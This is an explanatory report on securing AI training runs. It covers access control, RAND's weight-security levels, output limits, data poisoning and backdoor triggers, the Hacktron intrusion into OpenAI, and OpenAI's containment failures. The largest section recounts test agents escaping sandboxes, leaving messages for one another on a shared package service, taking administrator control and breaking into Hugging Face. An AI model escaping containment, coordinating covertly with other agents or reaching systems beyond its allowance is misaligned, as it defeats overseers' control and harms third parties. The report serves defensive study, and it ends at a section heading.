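# Security of the AI training run: access control, tamper detection, adversarial training and red-team evaluation

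## What a training run consists of and what it means to secure it

A training run is the computation that turns a collection of data and an initial neural network into a finished AI model. It can last for months and occupy thousands of specialised processors. It produces a set of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and changing them changes how it behaves. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run. Language models usually go through pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and then post-training, in which examples and rewards shape its behaviour. Securing the run means keeping its contents from unauthorised people, preventing unauthorised changes to the data, code and weights, and keeping the partly trained model inside the environment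 its developers assigned to it.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of one such run, in which three Swiss institutions, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, produced a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The project publishes nearly everything a company would keep to itself, which makes it an odd example for a discussion of secrecy, but it is a good one for most other purposes because the team also reports what went wrong.

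### From web pages to a released model

A training run starts with data. Apertus trains only on public datasets, and many public image datasets are lists of web addresses, so the team had to download the pictures itself through the supercomputer's shared internet connection. A small fraction of the addresses were on security blacklists. Requests to them set off the centre's alarms, and after repeated attempts internet providers blacklisted one of the centre's shared IP addresses, which put unrelated scientific work at risk. The team paused and built a proxy that checks every download against fresh threat lists. In the first production run, it rejected fewer than 0.01% of candidates. The proxy protects the network but doesn't detect whether a caption would teach the model something harmful, and for images and audio the project otherwise relied on whatever filtering the dataset publishers had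 done. The assets to secure at this stage are therefore the data and its provenance (the record of where it came from), and the people who handle the data include page owners and dataset publishers outside the project as well as its own engineers.

Next comes pretraining, which for version 1.5 resumed from the checkpoints of version 1.0. Xu and colleagues discarded their first attempt with the smaller model. They had set the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights, too high. The data was also scattered over personal directories with no single list of contents, so the launch scripts silently left out the best English web text, the mathematics and the code. The text loss, a running measure of prediction error, eventually recovered, but the test scores did not. The omission was accidental, but a team without a list of what the data mixture should contain would also struggle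 to notice tampering.

Securing the machines matters as much as securing the files. Alps, the supercomputer, serves many projects at once, and during this one the centre upgraded its operating system and graphics-chip driver. System administrators and hardware suppliers can therefore affect a run even if they never touch the training code. The logged pretraining of the larger model took roughly 870 hours, split over 130 separate jobs. A job that resumes a run has to load a checkpoint from storage, so it depends on the stored file being the right one. A full checkpoint of that model takes up about 1.2 terabytes, mostly bookkeeping for the training algorithm. The weights alone take up 132 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

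Post-training uses far less data, so individual choices matter more. Of the 3.7 million text samples in the first post-training stage, only about 16,000 teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Other developers' models wrote many of the worked solutions, and one of them rewrote safety answers while another judged the result. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. The score is the reward signal, so whoever controls the scoring program controls what the model learns to do. The Apertus team runs the scoring on a separate cluster of ordinary processors and executes code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The finished models sometimes claim that another company made them, for reasons that remain unexplained. The team found no other provider's identity in its post-training data and suspects subtler traces in text that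 other models had generated.

Before release, the team tested the candidate models by hand and gave the weights to three outside evaluators: the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland and two bodies of the Swiss defence ministry. The results could block the release. The team kept its detailed test criteria private because they could help a malicious user. After release, anyone who accepted the usage policy could download the models.

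At a commercial laboratory the stages are much the same, but the priorities differ. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) puts unreleased weights first among the assets to protect, along with "algorithmic secrets", and describes requiring several people to approve access to the storage holding the weights. The secrets are probably harder to guard. RAND, the research organisation whose five security levels range from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states, points out that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas methods are also recorded in documents, discussed in conversations and remembered by staff.

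### Confidentiality, integrity and containment

Confidentiality means that weights, data and methods are not disclosed to anyone without authority. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data, code or weights without authority. Both terms come from information security, along with a third, availability, which means that a system works when people need it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that the market protects availability well because outages cost money, that confidentiality gets growing attention, and that integrity gets too little. Containment, a newer concern, means keeping a model under training or test from reaching systems outside its assigned environment.

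Each of these can fail while the others hold. A thief who copies a checkpoint leaves the original unchanged, so any check for alterations would pass. A poisoned model may never have been stolen. In an essay that preceded the longer report, Banerjee's main complaint about security plans that cover only theft is that even perfect protection against copying leaves open whether someone has tampered with the model or its data. The finished Apertus weights are not confidential, by design, but a public office that runs them still has good reason to care whether its copy is the one the team released. A model can also leave its sandbox while its weights stay unaltered on the developer's disks, because it can act on outside systems through a network connection. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed escapes from test environments in 2026.

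One security failure can make another easier, even when each can happen without the other. An intruder who reads a company's data filters has breached only confidentiality, but now knows what kind of poisoned data would get past them.

### Outsiders, insiders and the model itself

Banerjee and Aarne list four threat actors: states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. The choice of defences depends more on what these actors can already access than on what they want, and grouping them by access gives three kinds of adversary.

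Outsiders have no legitimate access, so they must break in, trick someone who works for the developer, or influence the run from a distance through material the developer will collect. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to attempt tampering and financially motivated criminals are unlikely to, since a corrupted model earns a criminal little compared with stolen weights or ransomware.

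Insiders are people whose work gives them access. The Apertus report credits more than 120 people from eight institutions, though presumably not all of them had access to the run. This category overlaps with the previous one, because a state can recruit an employee. Insiders also include executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

The model being trained could also be a threat. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could interfere with the training of its successor to pass on those goals. They thought models could not yet do this but might soon be able to, and would have the opportunity because developers already use models to write code and hope to use them to automate research. Containment matters even if a model has no hidden goals, because an agent may find that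 the quickest way to complete its assigned task is to act outside its environment.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the American standards institute NIST, uses the word more broadly, for any adversary's interference with a model during training, whether through the data or the training process itself. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. In NIST's example, the trigger is a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier give the answer an attacker chose. For a language model, the trigger might be a phrase or a context, such as signs that the code belongs to a government agency.

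Poisoning is an attack, and a backdoor is one possible result. Poisoning can also make a model less capable in general, or give it a political slant that shows on every relevant question. Banerjee and Aarne think evaluators can find both of these effects fairly easily because they are so widespread. A model can also acquire a backdoor when the developer's own dataset contains no poisoned examples. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents trained on records of web browsing and tool use, successfully introduced backdoors in three ways: through poisoned training examples, a base model that already contained the backdoor, and a manipulated environment from which the developer gathers training data. A small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger appeared.

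### Securing the process, hardening the product, testing it

Access control, containment and tamper detection apply to the process that produces a model. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model itself on inputs chosen to make it fail, so that it fails less often on such inputs. In red-team evaluation, people or AI systems test the model and its safeguards by trying to make them fail. Industry documents divide the work in a similar way. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, covers measures that alter a model's weights or training, along with safeguards around the model, but leaves out organisational security. The term "red team" is used less consistently. In 2024, OpenAI wrote of red teams attacking its research environment, which meant its infrastructure rather than a model.

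All of this work happens during development, and the parts affect one another. Adversarial training is further training, so it brings new data to vet and new checkpoints to protect. Red-teamers need access to an unreleased model, which creates a security risk, and their findings may lead to another round of training.

None of the three can replace another, though. A perfectly secured run can still produce a model that complies with harmful requests. On one benchmark, the released 8-billion-parameter Apertus model complied with 1.3% of plain harmful requests but with 31.5% of those that used human-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals. Hardening lasts only while the weights stay unchanged. Xu and colleagues note that further training can remove refusals from an openly released model, so their testers also examined versions with the refusals removed. A red team that does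 not know a trigger will very likely miss the backdoor behind it. Its findings also apply only to the file it tested, and Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about an attacker who swaps in a different one. They propose a signed record at each stage, along with a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if the file does.

### Three hard cases

Suppose somebody publishes a poisoned web page and a crawler collects it. The stored copy matches the page, its checksum is correct, and everyone who handled it had permission. On a strict reading the data's integrity is intact, even though the data is plainly poisoned. NIST instead defines an integrity violation by its effect, a system forced to produce what the attacker wants. Something close to the web page example has apparently happened twice. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator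 gave DeepSeek's R1 model a backdoor by planting text in public code repositories. Banerjee describes the same researcher doing this to xAI's Grok 4 by accident, because the training data contained so many of his posts about defeating safeguards that his name alone became a trigger. The second case has no attacker, so it is not poisoning under NIST's definition. Access control cannot prevent such cases because nobody needs unauthorised access, so the defence has to come from examining the data and the model.

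In the reverse case, a faulty chip silently alters a calculation without any adversary being involved. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy of attacks. But integrity means the absence of unauthorised change, whatever the motive, and the weights are no longer what the data and code should have produced. Before each job starts, Apertus checks the graphics chips on every node and the links between machines, which catches chips that are already faulty but not those that fail during the job. Banerjee and Aarne expect random damage to weights to show up at once as a jump in the loss. That is surely right for severe damage, but the discarded Apertus run is a reason to doubt it for milder damage, since the run's text loss recovered and its abilities did not. A check that compares the computation with what it should have been would catch both faults and sabotage, without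 having to distinguish between them.

The last case is an employee who is authorized to edit the reward code and changes it for private ends. This breaks no access rule. It also adds no harmful examples to the data, so it counts as poisoning only in NIST's broader sense. If the change gives the model a lasting disposition to serve one person or group, the result is what Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty, which needs no trigger. The change violates integrity only if "authority" attaches to the change itself rather than to the person making it, and that is the only useful reading. Some controls already work that way, such as OpenAI's rule that several people must approve infrastructure code before it goes into use. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the main American computer-crime statute covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately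 hold. Executives are harder to guard against, because the person who wants the change may also be the person who grants the authority. In that case, only a record that the executive cannot rewrite would show what the run was supposed to do.

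## Access control: who and what may reach the weights, data, code and machines

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine which person, program or model may read, change or run what. Its principles are much older than AI. Programs need permissions as much as people do, because software does most of the reading of data, writing of checkpoints and moving of files between machines during a run.

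### One request to copy a checkpoint

For example, a researcher who wants to study how a model's refusals develop during training might ask to copy last Tuesday's checkpoint to a second cluster.

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. A researcher who wants to copy a checkpoint for an experiment, for example, should be able to read that checkpoint and write to one location, but not delete the original or browse other checkpoints stored beside it. If the experiment needs only the model's answers, least privilege may mean refusing the copy and letting the researcher query the checkpoint where it is stored. In practice, companies tend to grant broader roles to avoid repeated access requests. OpenAI manages research permissions through a service called AccessManager, and in 2024 it described using GPT-4 there to suggest more specific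 roles to people who would otherwise request general ones. Staff still check the suggestions because the model can propose the wrong role.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that nobody can both carry it out and conceal it. A researcher requests access, someone else approves the request, and neither can alter the log. Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single decision. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each instance of copying the full weights, and that each approval cover a fixed number of copies. The rule offers little protection if an engineer can force a change through or open the files directly without the usual tools. An approver who accepts forty requests a day with little scrutiny also weakens it, and this is probably harder to find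 in an audit.

Permissions should expire. OpenAI's grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless someone renews them. For logins, RAND recommends that people use a physical security key again if they last authenticated more than about 60 seconds ago. Expiry limits what a thief can do with a stolen login. It also addresses the much more common problem of people who change teams and keep their old permissions for years.

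Logs record who did what. They don't prevent copying, but they let investigators work out how it happened, provided the person responsible can't edit them. RAND calls for logs whose existing entries can't be changed, and for people to read a sample of them. It also wants employees to know about the monitoring, partly as a deterrent. Colleagues notice things that logs miss. RAND cites a US defence department report in which co-workers had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data.

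The same request could come from an AI agent working for the researcher. If the agent runs under the researcher's own account, it can reach everything the researcher can, which violates least privilege even though nobody decided to grant the agent that access. Giving each agent or job its own identity with narrower permissions avoids this. OpenAI did something like this for computing jobs in 2024, when it assigned roles to workloads as well as to people.

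### RAND's five security levels

How strict the answer to the researcher should be depends on who might try to steal the checkpoint. Most discussion of this now uses the scale in RAND's 2024 report. RAND had some reason to think the problem was real, because at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked and could not be recalled. The report cites a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

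The team interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies, and drew up a list of 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone might steal weights. Most of them have worked against real organisations. RAND sorts them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing or misusing existing credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
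- going round it, for example through a less secure spare copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model from its answers
- eavesdropping and other ways into data or networks that look closed
- physical entry, up to and including a military takeover
- suppliers of equipment, software and services
- bribery, extortion and the planting of employees

It then defines five classes of attacker, each with all the abilities of the class below it. The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed through each vector against an average technology company. A defence first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it blocks. Eight vectors are feasible only for states and organisations of similar ability, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

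| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access for relevant staff only, a log of who opened the weights, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, physical login keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central storage sites, interfaces that hinder copying, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
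| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formally verified hardware, eight independent layers |

The steps between levels are very uneven. The first two levels are mostly standard good practice, and RAND's experts largely agreed about them. SL2 leaves out insiders entirely, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers them and assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as an employee's login or an undiscovered software flaw. It therefore requires a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and fresh screening every six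 months for anyone with access to the weights. At SL4, general-purpose hardware no longer counts as trustworthy at the most critical points. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's scores fall roughly in the middle of these opinions, so the boundary between SL3 and SL4 reflects informed judgement rather than measurement.

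RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights, and deliberately excludes poisoned data, tampering and the security of source code. A high level of security against one category of attack doesn't make up for a low level against another, because each category is a separate way to reach the weights. For example, excellent network security doesn't help if someone left a second copy of the weights on a badly configured server.

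### Making the weights hard to carry off

The most basic control is to keep few copies of the weights. At SL2, researchers may make their own copies on internal servers, as long as the security team can find those copies and the same protections apply. At SL3, researchers may not make their own copies, and the weights are kept in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service. RAND treats this centralisation as a precondition for most of the controls that follow, because a company cannot monitor copies it does not know it has.

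Encryption protects those copies in storage and in transit but not in use, because the processors must decrypt the weights to compute with them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts weights with other valuable digital secrets that can stay permanently offline, such as the master keys used to certify the identity of websites and the "cold wallets" that hold cryptocurrency. Weights are useful only when they are running, on machines that researchers or customers can reach.

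Hardened interfaces address that problem by letting people use the weights without reading them. RAND describes three designs that would satisfy SL3. The first restricts people to functions that the security team has reviewed. A customer can send and receive text. A trusted researcher who is fine-tuning a model can send inputs forward through the network and corrections back through it, which is most of what training requires, while the weights stay on the server. Reviewers have to look for small leaks as well as obvious "copy" commands, because someone can recover the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that reveals a tiny piece of it.

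In the second design, researchers may run any code on the server, but only a small amount of data may leave it. The third design is a room where engineers work freely on machines with no connection to anything else, and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves. It relies on people being unable to take much information out in memory or on paper. This design suits the most open-ended research but is expensive to provide for many people.

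At SL3, RAND would allow 100 people to run arbitrary code behind an output limit, 50 to use the isolated room and only 20 to copy the weights. The researcher with the checkpoint would probably have to ask someone on the list of 20 to copy it, or move the experiment to where the checkpoint is.

**Confidential computing.** The gap that ordinary encryption leaves, the moment of use, is what confidential computing tries to close. The processor keeps data encrypted in the rest of the machine and decrypts it only inside a protected area of its own hardware. OpenAI hoped in May 2024 for three things from accelerators, the chips that train and run large models: that each could prove its identity and condition, that weights could stay encrypted until they were loaded on the chip, and that a developer could encrypt weights so that only particular chips could open them. A thief who took over the surrounding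 server, or a technician at the cloud company, would then find only scrambled files. (The proof of identity is called attestation, and it also has uses as evidence about a run.)

The experts in RAND's study overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though they disagreed about much else. But they and OpenAI were judging the first accelerators to offer it. In mid-2024, RAND said the technology was not ready for production use, and OpenAI thought that both hardware and software needed investment to reach the speed and scale that large language models demand. Versions for ordinary processors had already proved vulnerable, and OpenAI expected accelerators to be no better. Confidential computing keeps out people who control the machine but have no right to the model. Even with better chips, it will not stop an authorised user whose approved program sends the weights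 somewhere else.

**Limits on outbound data.** Controls on data leaving the environment can restrict where it goes or how much leaves. In 2024, OpenAI's research network blocked all outgoing traffic except to addresses on an approved list. Limits on quantity give the developer an unusual advantage, because weights are enormous and most legitimate results are small.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and the connection out of the secure environment carries at most 1 megabit per second. A complete copy would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days of continuous transfer, giving a security team that long to notice.

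The real margin is smaller because a thief may accept a compressed copy that stores each weight in 4 bits, and such copies perform decently. If the original used 16 bits, the 185 days shrink to about 46. In some designs, part of the network might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of the file size, which in this example leaves under 19 days. Smaller models get little protection. The released weights of the larger Apertus model, at 132 gigabytes, would cross the same connection in about 12 days even without compression.

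A cap on output needs to cover all accounts combined, since an intruder who has taken over one account may well take over others. RAND proposes keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, and separately suggests that each approved researcher might have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, for up to 50 accounts. One researcher with that quota would need more than 80 years to remove a 1-terabyte model, but 50 accounts together could remove 600 gigabytes in a year, sixty times the proposed total.

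Some of RAND's experts called output limits incredibly useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work. Others said they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The disagreement may be partly about where the limit is placed. A limit inside the training cluster would be hopeless, because a run constantly writes checkpoints of a terabyte or more. A limit on a popular public service is also difficult, because the service sends out a great deal of text. The case for a limit looks strong at the edge of a research environment, where most of what needs to leave is graphs and test scores.

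### Why ideas are harder to guard

All of this depends on weights being large and stored in known places, but the methods behind them are neither large nor kept in known places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It lists 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and defines five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker.

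Among language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A rival who learns a developer's methods gets some of that progress without paying for the research, and can apply it to models the developer has never built.

An insight may fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of somebody's screen. The connection that would take 185 days to transfer the weights could transfer it in a fraction of a second. Access lists also help less, because many more people need to know how a model works than need to copy it. Participants in the 2026 study rated recruiting staff and similar human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Attackers often don't need to recruit anyone, because employees unintentionally reveal insights in conference talks and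 casual conversation.

According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 and took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so by the standard of weight security, OpenAI's security succeeded.

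Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people and few machines hold a complete insight. At level 2, people receive only the information they need. Level 3 makes this formal, with classified categories of information and separate network segments. Levels 4 and 5 involve isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, government-style vetting of staff, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These levels are in addition to protection for the weights, which is needed partly because anyone who obtains the weights can work out some of the methods from them. A company may reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

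That combination seems likely to become common, if only because it is cheap. It also means that a capable state could learn how to build the next model even if it failed to steal the current one.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's June 2024 description of its research infrastructure is still unusually concrete. Besides the expiring permissions and the list of approved destinations, it covers the automated systems that build and test infrastructure code. Those systems hold passwords and keys, so the company restricts who can create, open or trigger them. Software also compares the infrastructure with its intended configuration, usually several times a day, and corrects any differences. Some higher-risk tasks run with an extra layer of isolation. OpenAI deliberately withheld details of how it detects intruders, which is sensible but means outsiders can't assess that part.

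OpenAI wrote its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Much like the company's 2024 description, it promises encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs for unreleased weights. It also commits OpenAI to screening employees and contractors, and to limiting the rate at which authorised staff can draw on model parameters through an interface. The 2024 description mentioned neither measure, and both are close to what RAND asks for at SL3. However, the framework uses the terms "authorized personnel" and "rate limited" without giving figures, whereas RAND specifies 20 people and 1% a year.

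Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a tier in the company's policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. Anthropic described more than a hundred security controls, including approval by two people for access to weights, a list of approved programs that restricts what staff computers can run, and limits on outbound bandwidth, which make the weights slow to steal because the files are so large. The standard does not cover attacks by the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025 to recommend a security level for each dangerous capability, using RAND's scale.

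The companies wrote these documents about themselves, so they are good evidence of what a developer considers necessary but weaker evidence that the controls work day to day.

### The Hacktron intrusion

In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron took over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached an internal code repository, The Hacker News reported that September. The testing was authorised under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The researchers estimated that it took them less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*.

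*三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经), gives the fullest account of how a three-person team used Claude to break into OpenAI's internal code repository. The repository holds much of the code for OpenAI's algorithms and software, but no model weights. The researchers could read some of its files, and they proposed one code change to prove their access. They stopped when they realised they could reach sensitive material. OpenAI described the result as limited reading and code-change activity in private repositories, far short of a full copy. It traced the intrusion to a fault in a supplier's software and another in the configuration of its own login system. It then revoked the affected credentials, narrowed what that type of login could do, and paid Hacktron $6,500.

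Keeping weights out of the code repository limited the damage, which supports separating assets. Being able to propose a change is also very different from being able to make one, if OpenAI still requires several people to approve code before it goes into use. But the people then using the employees' accounts could open things they should not have been able to open, and a login from a low-stakes service gave far more access than its purpose required. This was a clear failure of least privilege. It exposed code, which is one of the main places where a company's ideas reside, according to the RAND team's later analysis.

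The intrusion also casts doubt on how RAND matched attacks to classes of attacker. Hacktron had three people, ordinary subscriptions to AI services, and a restricted version of one Claude model that Anthropic offers to vetted security researchers. A newer Claude model, released while they were working, succeeded where the earlier one had failed. RAND warned in 2024 that its estimates described the feasibility of attacks at that time. If a small team can now do work that used to require senior specialists, then presumably weaker classes of attacker can carry out some attacks that RAND reserved for stronger ones, and each security level protects against less than its label suggests.

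### What tight access costs

Researchers object that these controls slow them down. They routinely copy, compare, break and discard checkpoints without planning to, and an experiment that needs two signatures and a security review may never be run. OpenAI partly agrees. Its 2024 description says that researchers need enough access to be productive and that exceptions are sometimes vital, with other controls to make up for them. In RAND's interviews, the most controversial measures at the higher security levels were those that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

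RAND's main reply is that better interfaces reduce the trade-off. Most people who use the weights don't need to read them freely, so a company can remove direct access from nearly everyone without changing their work much. This argument is persuasive for customers, most engineers and much fine-tuning, but much weaker for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. RAND acknowledges that popular software for both gives users full access to the weights and satisfies none of the three designs. The restrictions would therefore most hinder some of the people trying to find out whether a model is safe. They could work in the isolated room, though with drawbacks, and a developer that takes SL3 seriously should probably build it before taking their access away.

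Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the objection is even stronger for ideas, because protecting know-how restricts daily work more than protecting a file does. Research advances partly because people overhear problems that other teams are working on, and compartments are meant to prevent that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would leave the choice to each organisation, which can reserve the strict levels for the few insights that warrant them. The first two levels add little burden.

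Loose access also takes up working time, but later and all at once. 第一财经 reported that during the wider security audit after the Hacktron intrusion, OpenAI at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, and that they found and fixed several serious problems.

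## Containing the model while it is being trained

The model in training also has access to the developer's machines, and some of that access is unavoidable. This hardly matters during pretraining, because the model only receives data and returns predictions. But reinforcement learning (RL) tasks now include repairing programs, filling in spreadsheets and searching the web. The model has to run commands to do them, so the developer sets it up as an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser. Each attempt normally runs in a sandbox, and many sandboxes need some connection to the rest of the network, if only to install software.

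Before releasing a model, a developer runs capability tests without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to learn the most the model could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI noted in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) that a model in development may not have finished its safety training either. A model is therefore often least restricted in what it tries when its developer knows least about it.

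### From a missing file to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. This model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part.

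The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. They could fetch software packages from a shared internal service, which had its own internet connection for downloading them. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a file to the shared service, the first known case | No recorded response |
| 12–13 May | Left requests for one another there during training runs | No recorded response |
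| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team saw some of this at around that time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
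| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Detected unusual activity, stopped the tests, made the connection to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

The message board grew out of tasks that the agents could not complete. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents that its sandbox could not reach. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and at one point tried to get out through the package service, but it failed and left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Agents could leave such notes without breaking in because OpenAI had given the sandboxes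 a shared login to the service. Separate logins, as least privilege requires, would have made this harder.

By 27 June, responders had traced the suspicious traffic to ExploitGym and seen that agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. This was two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, and responders already knew most of what was happening. But an alert about hacking is easy to explain away during a hacking test, and the test continued. After the July outage, engineers fixed the known vulnerabilities and stopped giving new workloads the shared login, but the leaders of the response did not realise what the messages meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

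The OpenAI agents went to Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Most of the agents already had the string of text that the test asked for. They had read the public description of ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to also check how they had found the string. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

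Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. An alert on 19 July about activity on OpenAI's own network was the first to produce a useful lead. Responders then closed 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July they believed they had locked down the weights of the research model's family, but on 29 July they found one more checkpoint still in light use.

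### Two pauses in training

OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let workloads resume one by one. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned RL run was still on hold. The company attributed the slowdown to the intrusion and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy.

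The second pause followed a smaller failure. On 20 September, an internal model got online during a training run through a misconfigured network service, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's, adds that the system connected to another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. A Reuters story, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, describes the access as brief and limited. It dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause ending on 1 October fits 20 September.

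The September incident matters more than its size suggests because it happened after OpenAI had announced stronger isolation. It took only a configuration mistake, whereas agents in July had combined several previously unknown software flaws. Fixing all of those flaws would not have prevented the September incident.

### Layers that fail separately

OpenAI's main technical remedy is to put several independent barriers between a model and the outside world. Risky code now has to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the code away from the real one. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster, and a workload must not be able to change either set. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach. Its stated goal is that breaking into one workload or service should not be enough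 to reach the internet.

Whether containment layers fail independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gets past the sandbox in one attempt out of 100 and past the outer network controls in one out of 100. If these failures are independent, it gets past both in one attempt out of 10,000. If both layers trust the same package service, a single flaw in that service can defeat them together, and the odds move back towards one in 100. Even at one in 10,000, an RL run with a million attempts would produce about 100 escapes, and in July agents shared with one another what worked.

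The other large change is that OpenAI's most advanced models now train without the live internet. When a task calls for browsing, the model searches and reads a stored copy of the web. In August, OpenAI still planned to let some research workloads fetch live pages, case by case. By 23 October it had ruled this out for all frontier training until better safeguards exist. A stored copy has drawbacks: pages go out of date, some are missing, and the model can't practise on sites that respond to it. But it makes runs easier to audit, because the developer can look up exactly what the model read.

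"Offline" is a slight exaggeration, because training still needs connections for measuring progress, keeping logs and checking identities. Each connection leads to a service that might have flaws.

### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

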